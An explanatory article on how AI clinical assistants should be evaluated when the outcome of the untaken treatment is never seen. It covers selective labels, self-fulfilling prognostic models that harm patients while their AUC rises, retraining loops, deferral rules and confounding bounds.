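# How an AI clinical assistant should act when the alternative to its advice is never observed

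## Why the outcome of the other choice is never seen

An AI clinical assistant is software that reads a patient's record and gives a doctor an estimate, a recommendation or both. Some assistants are statistical models fitted to hospital data, and others are large language models that answer in prose. Doctors can soon check much of their advice. For example, a laboratory culture can show whether a predicted infection is present. Doctors can rarely check advice on an irreversible treatment decision this way, because the patient receives only one course of care and nobody can go back and try the other.

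A patient is in a coma after cardiac arrest. The heart is beating again, a ventilator does the breathing, and nobody knows how badly the brain is injured. An assistant puts the chance of recovery at 3%, where recovery means waking enough to follow spoken commands and leaving hospital alive. The doctors pass this on, the family agrees to withdrawal of life support (stopping ventilation and other life-sustaining treatment, usually because recovery seems very unlikely), and the patient dies. The hospital's file can't show whether the estimate was right, because it would look the same if the true chance had been zero or 30%.

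Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) report in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* that over 150,000 Americans a year enter hospital after resuscitation from cardiac arrest, many of them initially in a coma, and that around 70% die there. In their sample of 2,676 patients from one US academic medical centre, doctors withdrew life support from 1,650 (61.7%). Experts who reviewed deaths after life support was withdrawn for *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) thought some of the patients might have recovered.

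### One patient, two potential outcomes

Statisticians write the problem down with potential outcomes. Let $A=1$ if the doctors continue life support and $A=0$ if they withdraw it. Each patient then has two outcomes, $Y_1$ with treatment and $Y_0$ without, and each equals 1 for recovery and 0 for no recovery. The file holds only

$$Y = A\,Y_1 + (1-A)\,Y_0 .$$

The patient above had $A=0$, so the file contains $Y_0=0$. The missing $Y_1$ is that patient's counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened if the doctors had made the other choice.

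Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Nobody can observe both values on the same unit, and so nobody can observe the effect of the treatment on that unit. Holland put the stress on the word "observe", since knowledge can arrive by other routes, and described two of them. One is to assume that the unit stays the same over time. Flick a light switch on and then off, and you have seen both outcomes for the same room, provided the light was not flickering by itself. The other route gives up on the individual and asks about the average over a population:

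$$E(Y_1 - Y_0) = E(Y_1) - E(Y_0).$$

The two averages on the right can come from different people, which is what makes clinical trials possible.

An average effect can hide large effects on individuals, though. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Hernán and Robins, describes an invented family of twenty for whom both potential outcomes are known. Ten would die if all twenty received a heart transplant, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. The other eight would have the same outcome either way. A trial in a large population like this one would correctly find no average effect, but its data could not show which patients the transplant would kill and which it would save.

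The 3% also describes a group. If a hundred patients had files like this one and all stayed on life support, about three would recover. This is written $P(Y_1=1\mid X=x)$, where $X$ is what the file contains. One patient's outcome is too little evidence to judge the estimate, but the outcomes of several hundred such patients, all kept on support, would test it fairly well. Because support is withdrawn from most of these patients, they can't be part of that test, and we never learn whether each of them would have recovered.

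### Trials, past records, and decisions that erase the outcome

How much an assistant can learn despite the missing outcome depends on why it is missing.

A patient with diabetes and high blood pressure cannot both take a diuretic and go without it over the same years, so no one can know whether the drug saved that person's life. But researchers can sometimes estimate the drug's average effect by assigning it at random and comparing deaths between the treated and untreated groups, which otherwise differ only by chance. According to a course text from the University of California, San Francisco, such trials found that diuretics lower cardiovascular mortality in these patients.

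Before trials showed that diuretics save lives, a cohort study of patients in ordinary care had suggested that the drugs raise cardiovascular mortality. Patients with more severe cardiovascular disease were more likely to be given diuretics, so the treated group was sicker from the start. An assistant built on those records alone could well have advised against the treatment.

Past records show only the outcome of the treatment each patient received, and in medicine they are usually all there is. *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of cancer records that list the chemotherapy, the size of the tumour and the patient's history. Sicker patients tend to get more aggressive treatment. If the oncologist also considered how frail the patient looked, but nobody recorded it, the records have hidden confounding, which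 means they lack facts that influenced both the treatment choice and the outcome. The estimated effect can then even have the wrong sign. Collecting more records of the same kind does not help, because the bias would remain even with an infinite number of them.

A milder form of the problem, which has a remedy, occurs when the archive contains the confounding facts but a model can't use them at the bedside, as with laboratory results that the software can't easily read. *Counterfactual predictions under runtime confounding* (Coston, 2021) shows how to use the full archive to build a model that later needs only part of the information. The method requires that somebody recorded the facts. Coston concedes that progress is generally impossible if nothing at all is known about them.

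The problem is worse with withdrawal of life support than in the diuretics example, where outcomes could be counted in both groups. After withdrawal, $Y_0$ is death almost by definition, and it carries no information about $Y_1$, the outcome if support had continued. A trial that randomly assigned withdrawal would recover the group average, but it would end life support for people whose doctors expected them to wake. Researchers can instead follow patients whose life support was not withdrawn, as Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) did in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*. Where withdrawal is common, however, these patients are a selected group.

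### Selective labels and label indeterminacy

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome a model learns from. Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for people who received a certain decision. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), whose main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released that defendant. The difficulty, according to D'Amour (2025) in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve.

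Write $D=1$ when the decision leaves the outcome visible. In the coma example that means continued life support. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model fitted to visible outcomes estimates $P(Y\mid X, D=1)$, when the doctor wants $P(Y\mid X)$. It answers the question "how often do patients like this recover, among those whom doctors thought worth continuing?" The gap is easy to see if one splits the overall recovery rate under continued support in two:

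$$P(Y_1{=}1) = P(Y_1{=}1\mid D{=}1)\,P(D{=}1) + P(Y_1{=}1\mid D{=}0)\,P(D{=}0).$$

The records give every term except $P(Y_1=1\mid D=0)$, the recovery rate that the withdrawn patients would have had. In the sample that Schoeffer and colleagues used, $P(D=0)$ is 0.617, so without further assumptions the overall rate could lie anywhere in a band 61.7 percentage points wide. The top of that band, where every withdrawn patient would have recovered, is implausible, but narrowing the band requires an assumption that can't be tested with these records.

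Testing the model on patients with visible outcomes does not expose the problem, because the model learned from those patients. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most. Since the 1980s, medicine has called a version of this problem verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how this bias can mislead a model that checks ECG tracings for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Suppose doctors order the definitive test for patients with normal tracings only when something else about them is alarming. A normal tracing can then be associated with higher risk among tested patients.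 The model learns this pattern, although it results from how patients were selected for testing and does not hold among the untested.

Differences between decision-makers make some of the missing outcomes observable. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would hold, so we can see what those defendants do after release. Lakkaraju and colleagues built their evaluation method, "contraction", on this variation. Doctors vary too, but the method can't help with patients from whom every doctor would withdraw treatment. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the same point about statistical reweighting, which requires every kind of patient to have some chance of appearing among those whose outcomes are observed, since the model can only extrapolate to a kind that never appears.

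An untested chest-pain patient either has a disease or doesn't, and a test the next day might still show which. After life support is withdrawn, the patient dies, and no later test can show whether they would have recovered. Label indeterminacy occurs when a treatment decision makes the outcome of interest permanently unknowable. Schoeffer and colleagues, who introduced the term, use a somewhat broader definition, in which the labels must be unknowable and every way of filling them in must rest on unverifiable assumptions or arbitrary choices, so that there is no principled way to choose among them. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in traumatic brain injury and in the decision to start dialysis. It adds that a second cardiac arrest or the failure of several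 organs can hide a patient's chance of neurological recovery just as withdrawal does.

### What irreversibility adds

A doctor who doubts a blood pressure drug can stop it, watch what happens, and start it again. This is roughly Holland's light switch example, and the approach works tolerably for stable chronic conditions. A doctor who withdraws life support cannot try the other choice on the same patient, or correct the decision if new information arrives the next morning.

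Never seeing the other outcome also skews what people learn. If the assistant overestimates a patient's chance of waking and the doctors continue treatment, the error becomes clear when the patient never wakes. If it underestimates that chance and the doctors withdraw treatment, nobody finds out. Nearly all the errors that people discover are therefore overestimates, and a doctor or developer who adjusts to them will tend to become more pessimistic.

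The errors also differ in how much harm they do. Let $L$ be the loss from withdrawing support from a patient who would have recovered, and $c$ the loss from continuing it in one who would not. With a recovery chance of $p$, continuing is better when $pL > (1-p)c$, that is, when $p$ exceeds $c/(c+L)$. Schoeffer and colleagues note that clinicians often use a threshold of 1%. In this simple model, that implies $L = 99c$, meaning that a wrongful withdrawal counts as 99 times as bad as a futile continuation. The patient's 3% estimate is above the threshold, so the advice is to continue. An estimate of 0.5%, only two and a half percentage points lower, would have reversed the advice.

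Advice can create such lopsided errors in diagnosis too. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) assigns illustrative values, which count publicity as well as health, to the outcomes when a clinician reads for cancer with an AI system's help. A cancer the clinician finds only because of the AI scores +5, and one the clinician misses only because of the AI scores −30. On those two numbers alone, the system must produce more than six extra finds for each miss it causes to be worth using. The bigger difficulty is that one can't apply these values to real cases without knowing what the clinician would have decided unaided, which is another counterfactual.

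### What an assistant can do, and how to judge it

An assistant facing the comatose patient has more options than printing "3%":

- Recommend a course of action, such as continuing support for now.
- Give a range, say 1% to 10%. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest basing the stated uncertainty on how far predictions move when developers treat the missing outcomes differently, or on whether experts agreed about similar cases.
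- Ask for information, such as the result of a brain scan that is not yet in the file.
- Abstain, which means giving no recommendation on the case.
- Defer, which means abstaining and passing the decision to a clinician.

Many evaluations allow only an answer or an abstention. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, object that this merges cases where another fact might settle the matter with cases that need a clinician, even though the next step differs. The distinction matters here because more tests cannot remove all the uncertainty. A new scan may well sharpen the estimate, but doctors learned what scan results mean partly from earlier patients whose support they withdrew.

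Selective prediction means answering only when the system is confident enough. Formal rules for deferral build on the same idea, but they usually require the error rates of the system and the clinician. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that nobody can measure these rates on the unlabelled cases.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that the model places a randomly chosen patient who recovered above one who did not; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients given a 20% chance of recovery recover. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If all its estimates are halved, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a patient at 1.5% drops to 0.75% and crosses the 1% line. The Brier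 score, the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome, reflects both properties, and lower is better. If the patient at 3% recovers, the score for that case is $(0.03-1)^2 \approx 0.94$; if not, it is 0.0009. None of these measures can be calculated for patients whose support the doctors withdrew, because no one sees whether they would have recovered with continued support. Shen and colleagues observe that ordinary calibration is undefined in the subgroup where the exact probability matters most.

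Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, even when it is wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues worry that an assistant that hides its assumptions about missing outcomes will encourage this bias. They add that the usual measures of appropriate reliance, which are based on whether people override mistaken advice, do not work when no one can tell which advice was mistaken. For example, a doctor who would have waited three more days might see the 3% estimate and withdraw support. The file would then show a low estimate followed by a death, and an auditor who counted that death as a failure to recover would score the assistant as correct.

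## Proofs about predictions that bring about their own outcomes

A prediction model can score better after a hospital adopts it because some patients died who would otherwise have lived. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that this can happen and work out when, using a model simple enough to analyse completely.

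### From a prediction to a treatment policy

The model uses one yes-or-no fact about the patient, $X$, to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, $Y$. Its developers fit it to records from the old treatment policy. The hospital then turns the estimate $f(x)$ into a rule by choosing a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\pi_f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (treat)} & f(x) > \lambda \\ 0 \text{ (do not treat)} & f(x) \le \lambda \end{cases}$$

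When the outcome is bad, such as a heart attack, the rule is to give high-risk patients a preventive drug. The outcome can also be good, such as survival, and then the rule is to treat only patients who are likely to do well. Hospitals do this when a treatment is scarce or burdensome. In small cell lung cancer, for instance, prognostic scores help doctors avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

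The proofs assume that the old policy $\pi_0$ treated everyone or no one, that the new policy treats one group and not the other, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Treatment therefore changes for exactly one of the two groups. Under policy $i$ (old or new), the outcome rate in group $x$ is

$$\mu_i(x) = \pi_i(x)\,P(Y_1{=}1\mid x) + (1-\pi_i(x))\,P(Y_0{=}1\mid x).$$

When $Y=1$ is the good outcome, the model is harmful to a group if $\mu_f(x) < \mu_0(x)$. This happens when the new policy takes away a treatment that helped the group or adds one that harms it.

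A self-fulfilling prediction, in the ordinary sense, changes treatment and so makes the predicted outcome more likely. Van Amsterdam and colleagues use a narrower test that a hospital could run on its own data, which counts a model as self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. A model that changes nothing also meets this test. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* draws a distinction that the AUC can't capture. In a "transformative" prophecy the prediction changes the outcome, while in an "operative" one it changes only how the outcome comes about. If doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient, the prophecy is transformative if the patient would otherwise have woken and operative if the patient would never have woken.

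The first result is that the AUC can't fall after deployment if treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group, and must fall if treatment makes it less likely in both. Neither these conditions nor the conditions for harm include how well the model did on historical data. A hospital can therefore validate a model thoroughly, including on other hospitals' records, and still learn nothing about whether acting on its predictions will help.

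### The radiotherapy example

The paper's example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a medical centre decides to reserve it for the patients expected to live longest. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so these are the patients who benefit most from treatment.

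Van Amsterdam and colleagues assume that radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours. The invented numbers here allow it a small benefit:

| Six-month survival | Slow tumour | Fast tumour |
|---|---|---|
| With radiotherapy | 70% | 50% |
| Without radiotherapy | 65% | 30% |

Suppose the centre has 100 patients of each kind. It used to treat all 200, so the model learned to predict, correctly, that 70% of patients with slow tumours and 50% of those with fast tumours would survive six months. With a threshold of 60%, only patients with slow tumours now get radiotherapy. The number of patients who survive six months falls from $70+50=120$ to $70+30=100$, or from 60% to 50%, and all twenty extra deaths are among patients with fast tumours.

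Because the model makes only two different predictions, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity (the share of survivors who had slow tumours) and its specificity (the share of non-survivors who had fast tumours).

$$\text{Before: } \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{70}{120}+\tfrac{50}{80}\right)\approx 0.60 \qquad \text{After: } \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{70}{100}+\tfrac{70}{100}\right)=0.70$$

The model itself is the same as before. It ranks patients better because more of the people it ranked low have died.

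The centre could have made the same cut in treatments by giving radiotherapy to patients with fast tumours instead. Then $65+50=115$ patients would have survived, and the AUC would have been about 0.58. A committee that chose between the two rationing rules by AUC would pick the one that leads to fifteen more deaths.

### When a rise in AUC means harm

Only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC can rise only if the gap between the groups has widened. Either the group with the higher rate has moved up or the group with the lower rate has moved down. Anyone who knows the old policy knows which group moved, and can work out whether the move was good or bad for patients. This covers every case in which outcomes changed:

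| Predicted outcome | Old policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (treat likely survivors) | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good (treat likely survivors) | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad (treat high-risk patients) | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad (treat high-risk patients) | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy centre is in the first row. The last row describes much of preventive medicine, where a falling AUC is a good sign. The model identifies people at high risk, treatment lowers their risk, and they become harder to tell apart from everyone else. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the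 model appears to have overestimated the risk. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might switch it off. According to *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, this bias in measured performance grows as a model gets better at improving outcomes.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated whether harmful self-fulfilling models arise only under unusual conditions. Their grid, listed in full in their 2023 preprint, has more than 4,600 usable combinations of group size, baseline risk and treatment effect, with treatment multiplying the odds of the outcome by 0.4 to 2.5 in one of the groups. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared at ordinary effect sizes, even where the effect hardly differed between the groups, and in some of them the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They also appeared where treatment helped one group and hurt the other, a case the theorem leaves open.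 The calculations used no patient data, so they can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs in real hospitals.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for looking back at a model that a hospital adopted without a proper evaluation. They advise against using it to monitor new models.

### Why a useful model loses its calibration

Checking calibration seems a better safeguard. In the radiotherapy example, the check would raise an alarm because the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast tumours, and only 30% now survive. The second theorem shows what a hospital can and can't infer from such an alarm.

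Suppose the model is calibrated on the historical records. With two groups and two different predictions, this means $f(x)=\mu_0(x)$ in each group. If it is still calibrated after deployment, then $f(x)=\mu_f(x)$ as well, so the outcome rates haven't moved. But the change in each group's rate is

$$\mu_f(x)-\mu_0(x) = \big(\pi_f(x)-\pi_0(x)\big)\big(P(Y_1{=}1\mid x)-P(Y_0{=}1\mid x)\big),$$

and this is zero only if one of the two factors is zero. Either the group gets the same treatment as before, or the treatment makes no difference to its average outcome. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore changed neither group's outcome rate, and van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that it is of no use for treatment decisions. (Individual outcomes may still have changed, if as many patients gained as lost.)

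It follows that a model that changes outcomes must lose its calibration, so a calibration check will flag it whether it saves lives or causes deaths. To tell which, someone has to look at the direction of the change and at who stopped or started getting treatment.

With life support the alarm may hardly sound at all. Take 200 comatose patients in a hospital that used to continue support for everyone. Half would have a 40% chance of recovery with continued support and half would have 3%, and an assistant estimates both correctly. The hospital starts withdrawing support from the second group, and about three people die who would have recovered. The AUC goes up from 0.77 to 0.81. As for calibration, the assistant predicted three recoveries in the second group and the hospital saw none, which would happen by luck about one time in twenty even if the true rate were still 3%. The lower the estimate,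 the smaller the gap that withdrawal can open between prediction and result. (These numbers are invented. The evidence that actual withdrawals have cost recoveries comes from expert review and other clinical studies.)

### How retraining hides the harm

Many people who write about monitoring medical AI recommend updating a model when its performance drifts. Suppose the radiotherapy centre does this and refits its model to the patients it has seen since deployment:

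| | Before deployment | After deployment | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival, slow / fast | 70% / 50% | 70% / 50% | 70% / 30% |
| Observed survival, slow / fast | 70% / 50% | 70% / 30% | 70% / 30% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Overall survival | 60% | 50% | 50% |

The Brier score doesn't change at deployment, because a prediction of 50% scores 0.25 whether the patient lives or dies. After retraining, every measure of accuracy is at least as good as it was at the start, and calibration is perfect again. The new training data contain no sign that half the patients with fast tumours used to survive, and a prediction of 30% now looks like a stronger reason to withhold radiotherapy.

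Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same loop for a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body (ECMO). In their hypothetical case, a model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital's cut-off for ECMO is 10%, so the patient doesn't get it and dies. Developers retrain the model on cases like this one, and it then predicts 0%. ECMO may improve in the meantime, but no transplant patient gets it, so nobody finds out whether these patients could now survive with it.

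*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would stop the slide from 9% to 0%, but it would not undo the original decision, because 9% was already below the cut-off. In the radiotherapy case, the model would still predict 50% for fast tumours, and the centre would still leave them untreated.

Computer scientists call the study of such loops performative prediction, a term from *Performative Prediction* (2020) by Perdomo and colleagues. A prediction is performative if making it changes what happens. *Performative Prediction* analyzes what happens when developers keep retraining a model on the data its own use produces. Under certain smoothness conditions, the process settles at a model that retraining no longer changes, called a performatively stable model. If the conditions fail, it may never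 settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes retraining as a recurring chore because each new model soon shifts the data again.

The radiotherapy model settles after one round. It predicts 70% and 30%, the centre treats only slow tumours, and the resulting data match the predictions. Perdomo and colleagues warn that a stable model need not have the lowest performative risk, meaning the lowest error on the data it brings about. This one does, because with a threshold of 60% and the Brier score as the measure of error, no other pair of predictions gets below 0.21. Yet survival is 50%, compared with 60% when there was no model. In this theory the best model is the one that makes patients' outcomes most predictable, and in this case withholding radiotherapy from fast tumours makes them so.

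*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build predictors that shape outcomes and still pass every computationally feasible test of accuracy, and then asks whether such predictors are worth having. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) identifies a gap that matters more for hospitals, which is that the original framework leaves out the case where nobody has deployed a model. The framework can compare one model with the next, but it can't define the effect of introducing a model at all, which in the radiotherapy case is the ten-point loss.

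Newer work gives guarantees for learning under these conditions. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) describes a method, tested on credit defaults, for recalibrating a model step by step while keeping a chosen risk under control. Such a guarantee protects patients only if the chosen risk includes their outcomes and not just the prediction error. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) find a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, predictions are self-fulfilling for the people in the sample but self-defeating in the wider population. A hospital's own records would then confirm its model even though the model was wrong about everyone else.

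### How far the proofs reach

Van Amsterdam and colleagues deliberately studied a simple setting, and left continuous features, other kinds of rule and more varied earlier policies to future work. Their assumption about the earlier policy fits life support least well. Doctors were already withdrawing life support from many patients before any assistant was introduced, and they chose those patients by prognosis. The table can't be applied directly in such a case, because treatment may change for some patients in both groups.

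The calibration theorem also depends on the model having a single yes-or-no feature. With more features, different kinds of patient can share a prediction. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives an example of a model that predicts a 20% risk for fifty people. Forty are men whose true risk is 10% and ten are women whose true risk is 60%, so the average is right and the model counts as calibrated. If a change of treatment then caused two more events among the men and two fewer among the women, the average would stay at 20% and a calibration check on the whole group would miss the change. Someone who checked men and women separately would find it.

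The doctors in the proofs mechanically follow a threshold. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) replaces this rule with a perfectly rational doctor who treats the prediction as evidence. Suppose a model predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the patients in its training data had minimal treatment, aggressive treatment might help this one. If they had the most aggressive treatment available, palliative care is probably kinder. The same prediction therefore supports opposite decisions, depending on what the doctor believes about the training data.

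In simulations by Nyberg and colleagues, a doctor with one false belief chooses between two doses of chemotherapy. When the false belief was about how well the drug works, seeing the model's prediction corrected it and patients did better. When it was about the doses that earlier patients had received, the doctor could make worse decisions with the model than without it. The researchers add that perfect calibration wouldn't help, because a forecast that is right under the old treatment policy doesn't show what a different treatment would do. These results are for simulated patients, linear relationships and a single prediction, and real doctors don't reason perfectly. They still show that a model can cause harm even when the doctor doesn't follow it blindly.

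An assistant could remove some of this ambiguity by stating which treatment its estimate assumes, for example "50% with radiotherapy" instead of "50%". Balcarcel et al. and van Amsterdam et al. both favour models that estimate the outcome under each available treatment. Those models need trial data, or records without hidden confounding. The radiotherapy centre could not have built one from its own files, because it had treated everybody and so had no records of untreated fast-growing tumours.

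Accuracy is more informative when a prediction can't alter the fact it is checked against. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) use data from an earlier randomised trial to put limits on the benefit of an updated model that nobody has trialled. They assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. In a simulation built on court data, with outcomes scored from 0 to 1, this assumption reduced the width of the range of possible average outcomes from 0.70 to 0.33. The method also requires that predictions have no influence on the true label. That is reasonable for pneumonia on a chest X-ray, because the software's output doesn't change whether the patient has it. The requirement fails for survival, as in the radiotherapy example, where "will not survive" became correct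 for twenty more patients because the centre acted on it.

A direct way to find out whether predictions change outcomes is to hand them out at random, as Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose in *Actions Have Consequences*. If the outcome rate is $\alpha_1$ after one prediction and $\alpha_0$ after the other, and $\bar\alpha$ is the average of the two rates, the minimum number of cases per group at the usual 5% significance level works out as

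$$N = 3.841 \times \frac{2\,\bar\alpha\,(1-\bar\alpha)}{(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)^2}.$$

This gives about 46 patients per group for the fast tumours, with rates of 50% and 30%, and about 126 for the comatose patients, with rates of 3% and zero. Both figures are on the low side, because with groups of this size the expected difference only just reaches significance. Groups of this size are feasible, but the experiment can't be run because it would mean withdrawing life support from people on the basis of a random prediction. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that collecting such data could be unethical in some settings.

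Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising which caregivers get access to the model, then comparing the two groups' patient outcomes. Caregivers still make every decision on clinical grounds. If access to the model leads to fewer recoveries, researchers will see it in the totals.

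## Formal rules for when to recommend and when to defer

Before a randomised trial can show whether an assistant helps patients overall, the assistant's developers must decide which patients it should advise on. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traces the basic rule to Chow, who showed in 1970 that a classifier should abstain whenever its probability of error exceeds the penalty for abstaining, where an error has a penalty of 1.

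Take an assistant that predicts infections, so that a laboratory culture later shows whether it was right. Here are 1,000 invented patients:

| Cases | Patients | Chance of error | Errors if the assistant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 2% | 12 |
| Less clear | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Hard | 100 | 40% | 40 |

If the assistant answers all 1,000 cases, it makes 82 errors. If it skips the 100 hard cases, its coverage (the share of cases it answers) falls to 90%, and its error rate on the cases it answers falls from 8.2% to 4.7%. Skipping the 300 less clear cases as well lowers the error rate to 2%, but coverage falls to 60%. If the doctors' time spent on each skipped case counts as 0.15 of an error, the total loss is 82 when the assistant skips nothing, 57 when it skips only the hard cases and 72 when it skips both groups. Chow's rule gives the lowest of these losses because it skips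 only cases with a chance of error above 15%, which here are the hard cases.

The doctor who takes over can also be wrong, and learning to defer accounts for this. Madras and colleagues (2018), for instance, studied systems in which an expert decides the cases that the model passes on. Suppose doctors get 35 of every 100 hard cases wrong, and the time they spend on those cases counts as much as 15 more errors. Deferring all 100 is then as bad as 50 errors. If the assistant would get 40 wrong, it should answer them itself.

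Mozannar and Sontag (2020) worked out how to train a system that can defer. *When to Act and When to Ask* (Ghoummaid and Shalit, 2024) describes their method as a classification problem in which "defer" is one more possible answer. The developers use the true label to calculate a penalty for each answer, then train the system on an objective whose minimum is also the minimum of the original problem.

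### What is missing for treatment decisions

Nobody can determine whether a treatment decision was wrong, because the right answer depends on both potential outcomes, only one of which is observed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* that past records also have no labels for when to defer.

Sawarni and colleagues assume a value for abstention. When the system abstains, it is credited with the average of the two potential outcomes, as if a coin had chosen the treatment, plus a fixed bonus $p$. If $\tau(x)$ is the average effect of treatment in patients with record $x$, the better option improves on a coin flip by $|\tau(x)|/2$. The system should therefore abstain when $|\tau(x)| < 2p$. With a bonus of 2 percentage points of survival, it should abstain if treatment changes survival by less than 4 points.

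Their algorithm uses half the data to find all the treatment rules that do nearly as well as the best one, and considers abstaining where those rules disagree with the best one. Counting the bonus for abstaining, the shortfall against the best rule that always answers shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records, instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many records would cut it roughly a hundredfold instead of tenfold. But the proofs assume no hidden confounding. The developers also choose the bonus, which is the same for every patient, and the method can't identify where doctors do better than a coin flip.

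### Bounds that need no assumptions

Suppose doctors treated 80% of the patients with a certain record, and 60% of those patients survived. Of the 20% they did not treat, 50% survived. A simple comparison credits the treatment with 10 points of survival. Let $q_1$ be the survival rate that the untreated patients would have had with treatment, and $q_0$ the rate that the treated patients would have had without it. Then

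$$P(Y_1{=}1) = 0.8\times 0.6 + 0.2\,q_1, \qquad P(Y_0{=}1) = 0.2\times 0.5 + 0.8\,q_0 .$$

Nobody has observed $q_1$ or $q_0$, and each could be anything from 0 to 1. Survival therefore lies between 48% and 68% if doctors treat everyone, and between 10% and 90% if they treat no one. The effect of treatment is the first figure minus the second, so it lies between $48-90=-42$ and $68-10=+58$ percentage points.

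This interval is 100 points wide, as it would be for any shares and survival rates. It always includes zero, because any set of records is compatible with a treatment that makes no difference to anybody. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (2026) uses $\sigma$ for the noise in an estimate and $k$ for how far the true effect could lie from the quantity that the data estimate. A larger sample reduces $\sigma$ but not $k$.

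Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that researchers should be willing to report bounds like these. The common alternative is an exact prediction based on unsupported assumptions, which Manski calls "incredible certitude". An assistant would be making this mistake if it told a doctor "+10 points" from these records. But a doctor can't do much with "somewhere between −42 and +58". To give a more useful answer, the developers have to add an assumption, and comparing that answer with the bounds makes it easy to see how much of it comes from the assumption.

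### A limit on hidden confounding

Most of the deferral methods for confounded records use the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan proposed in 2006. Let $e(x)$ be the share of patients with record $x$ whom doctors treated, and let $e(x,u)$ be a patient's chance of treatment given the hidden facts $u$ as well. The model assumes that the hidden facts change the odds of treatment by at most a factor $\Lambda$:

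$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))} \;\le\; \Lambda .$$

If $\Lambda=1$, there is no hidden confounding. For larger values, $q_1$ is a weighted average of the outcomes of the treated patients, with weights between $1/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$ that average 1. Giving the survivors as much weight as these limits allow produces the upper bound, and giving them as little as possible produces the lower. With $\Lambda=2$, $q_1$ must lie between 30% and 80%. The same calculation for $q_0$ gives 25% to 75%. For the example, the results are:

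| Limit $\Lambda$ | Survival if all treated | Survival if none treated | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| 1.25 | 58% to 62% | 42% to 58% | 0 to +20 |
| 2 | 54% to 64% | 30% to 70% | −16 to +34 |
| No limit | 48% to 68% | 10% to 90% | −42 to +58 |

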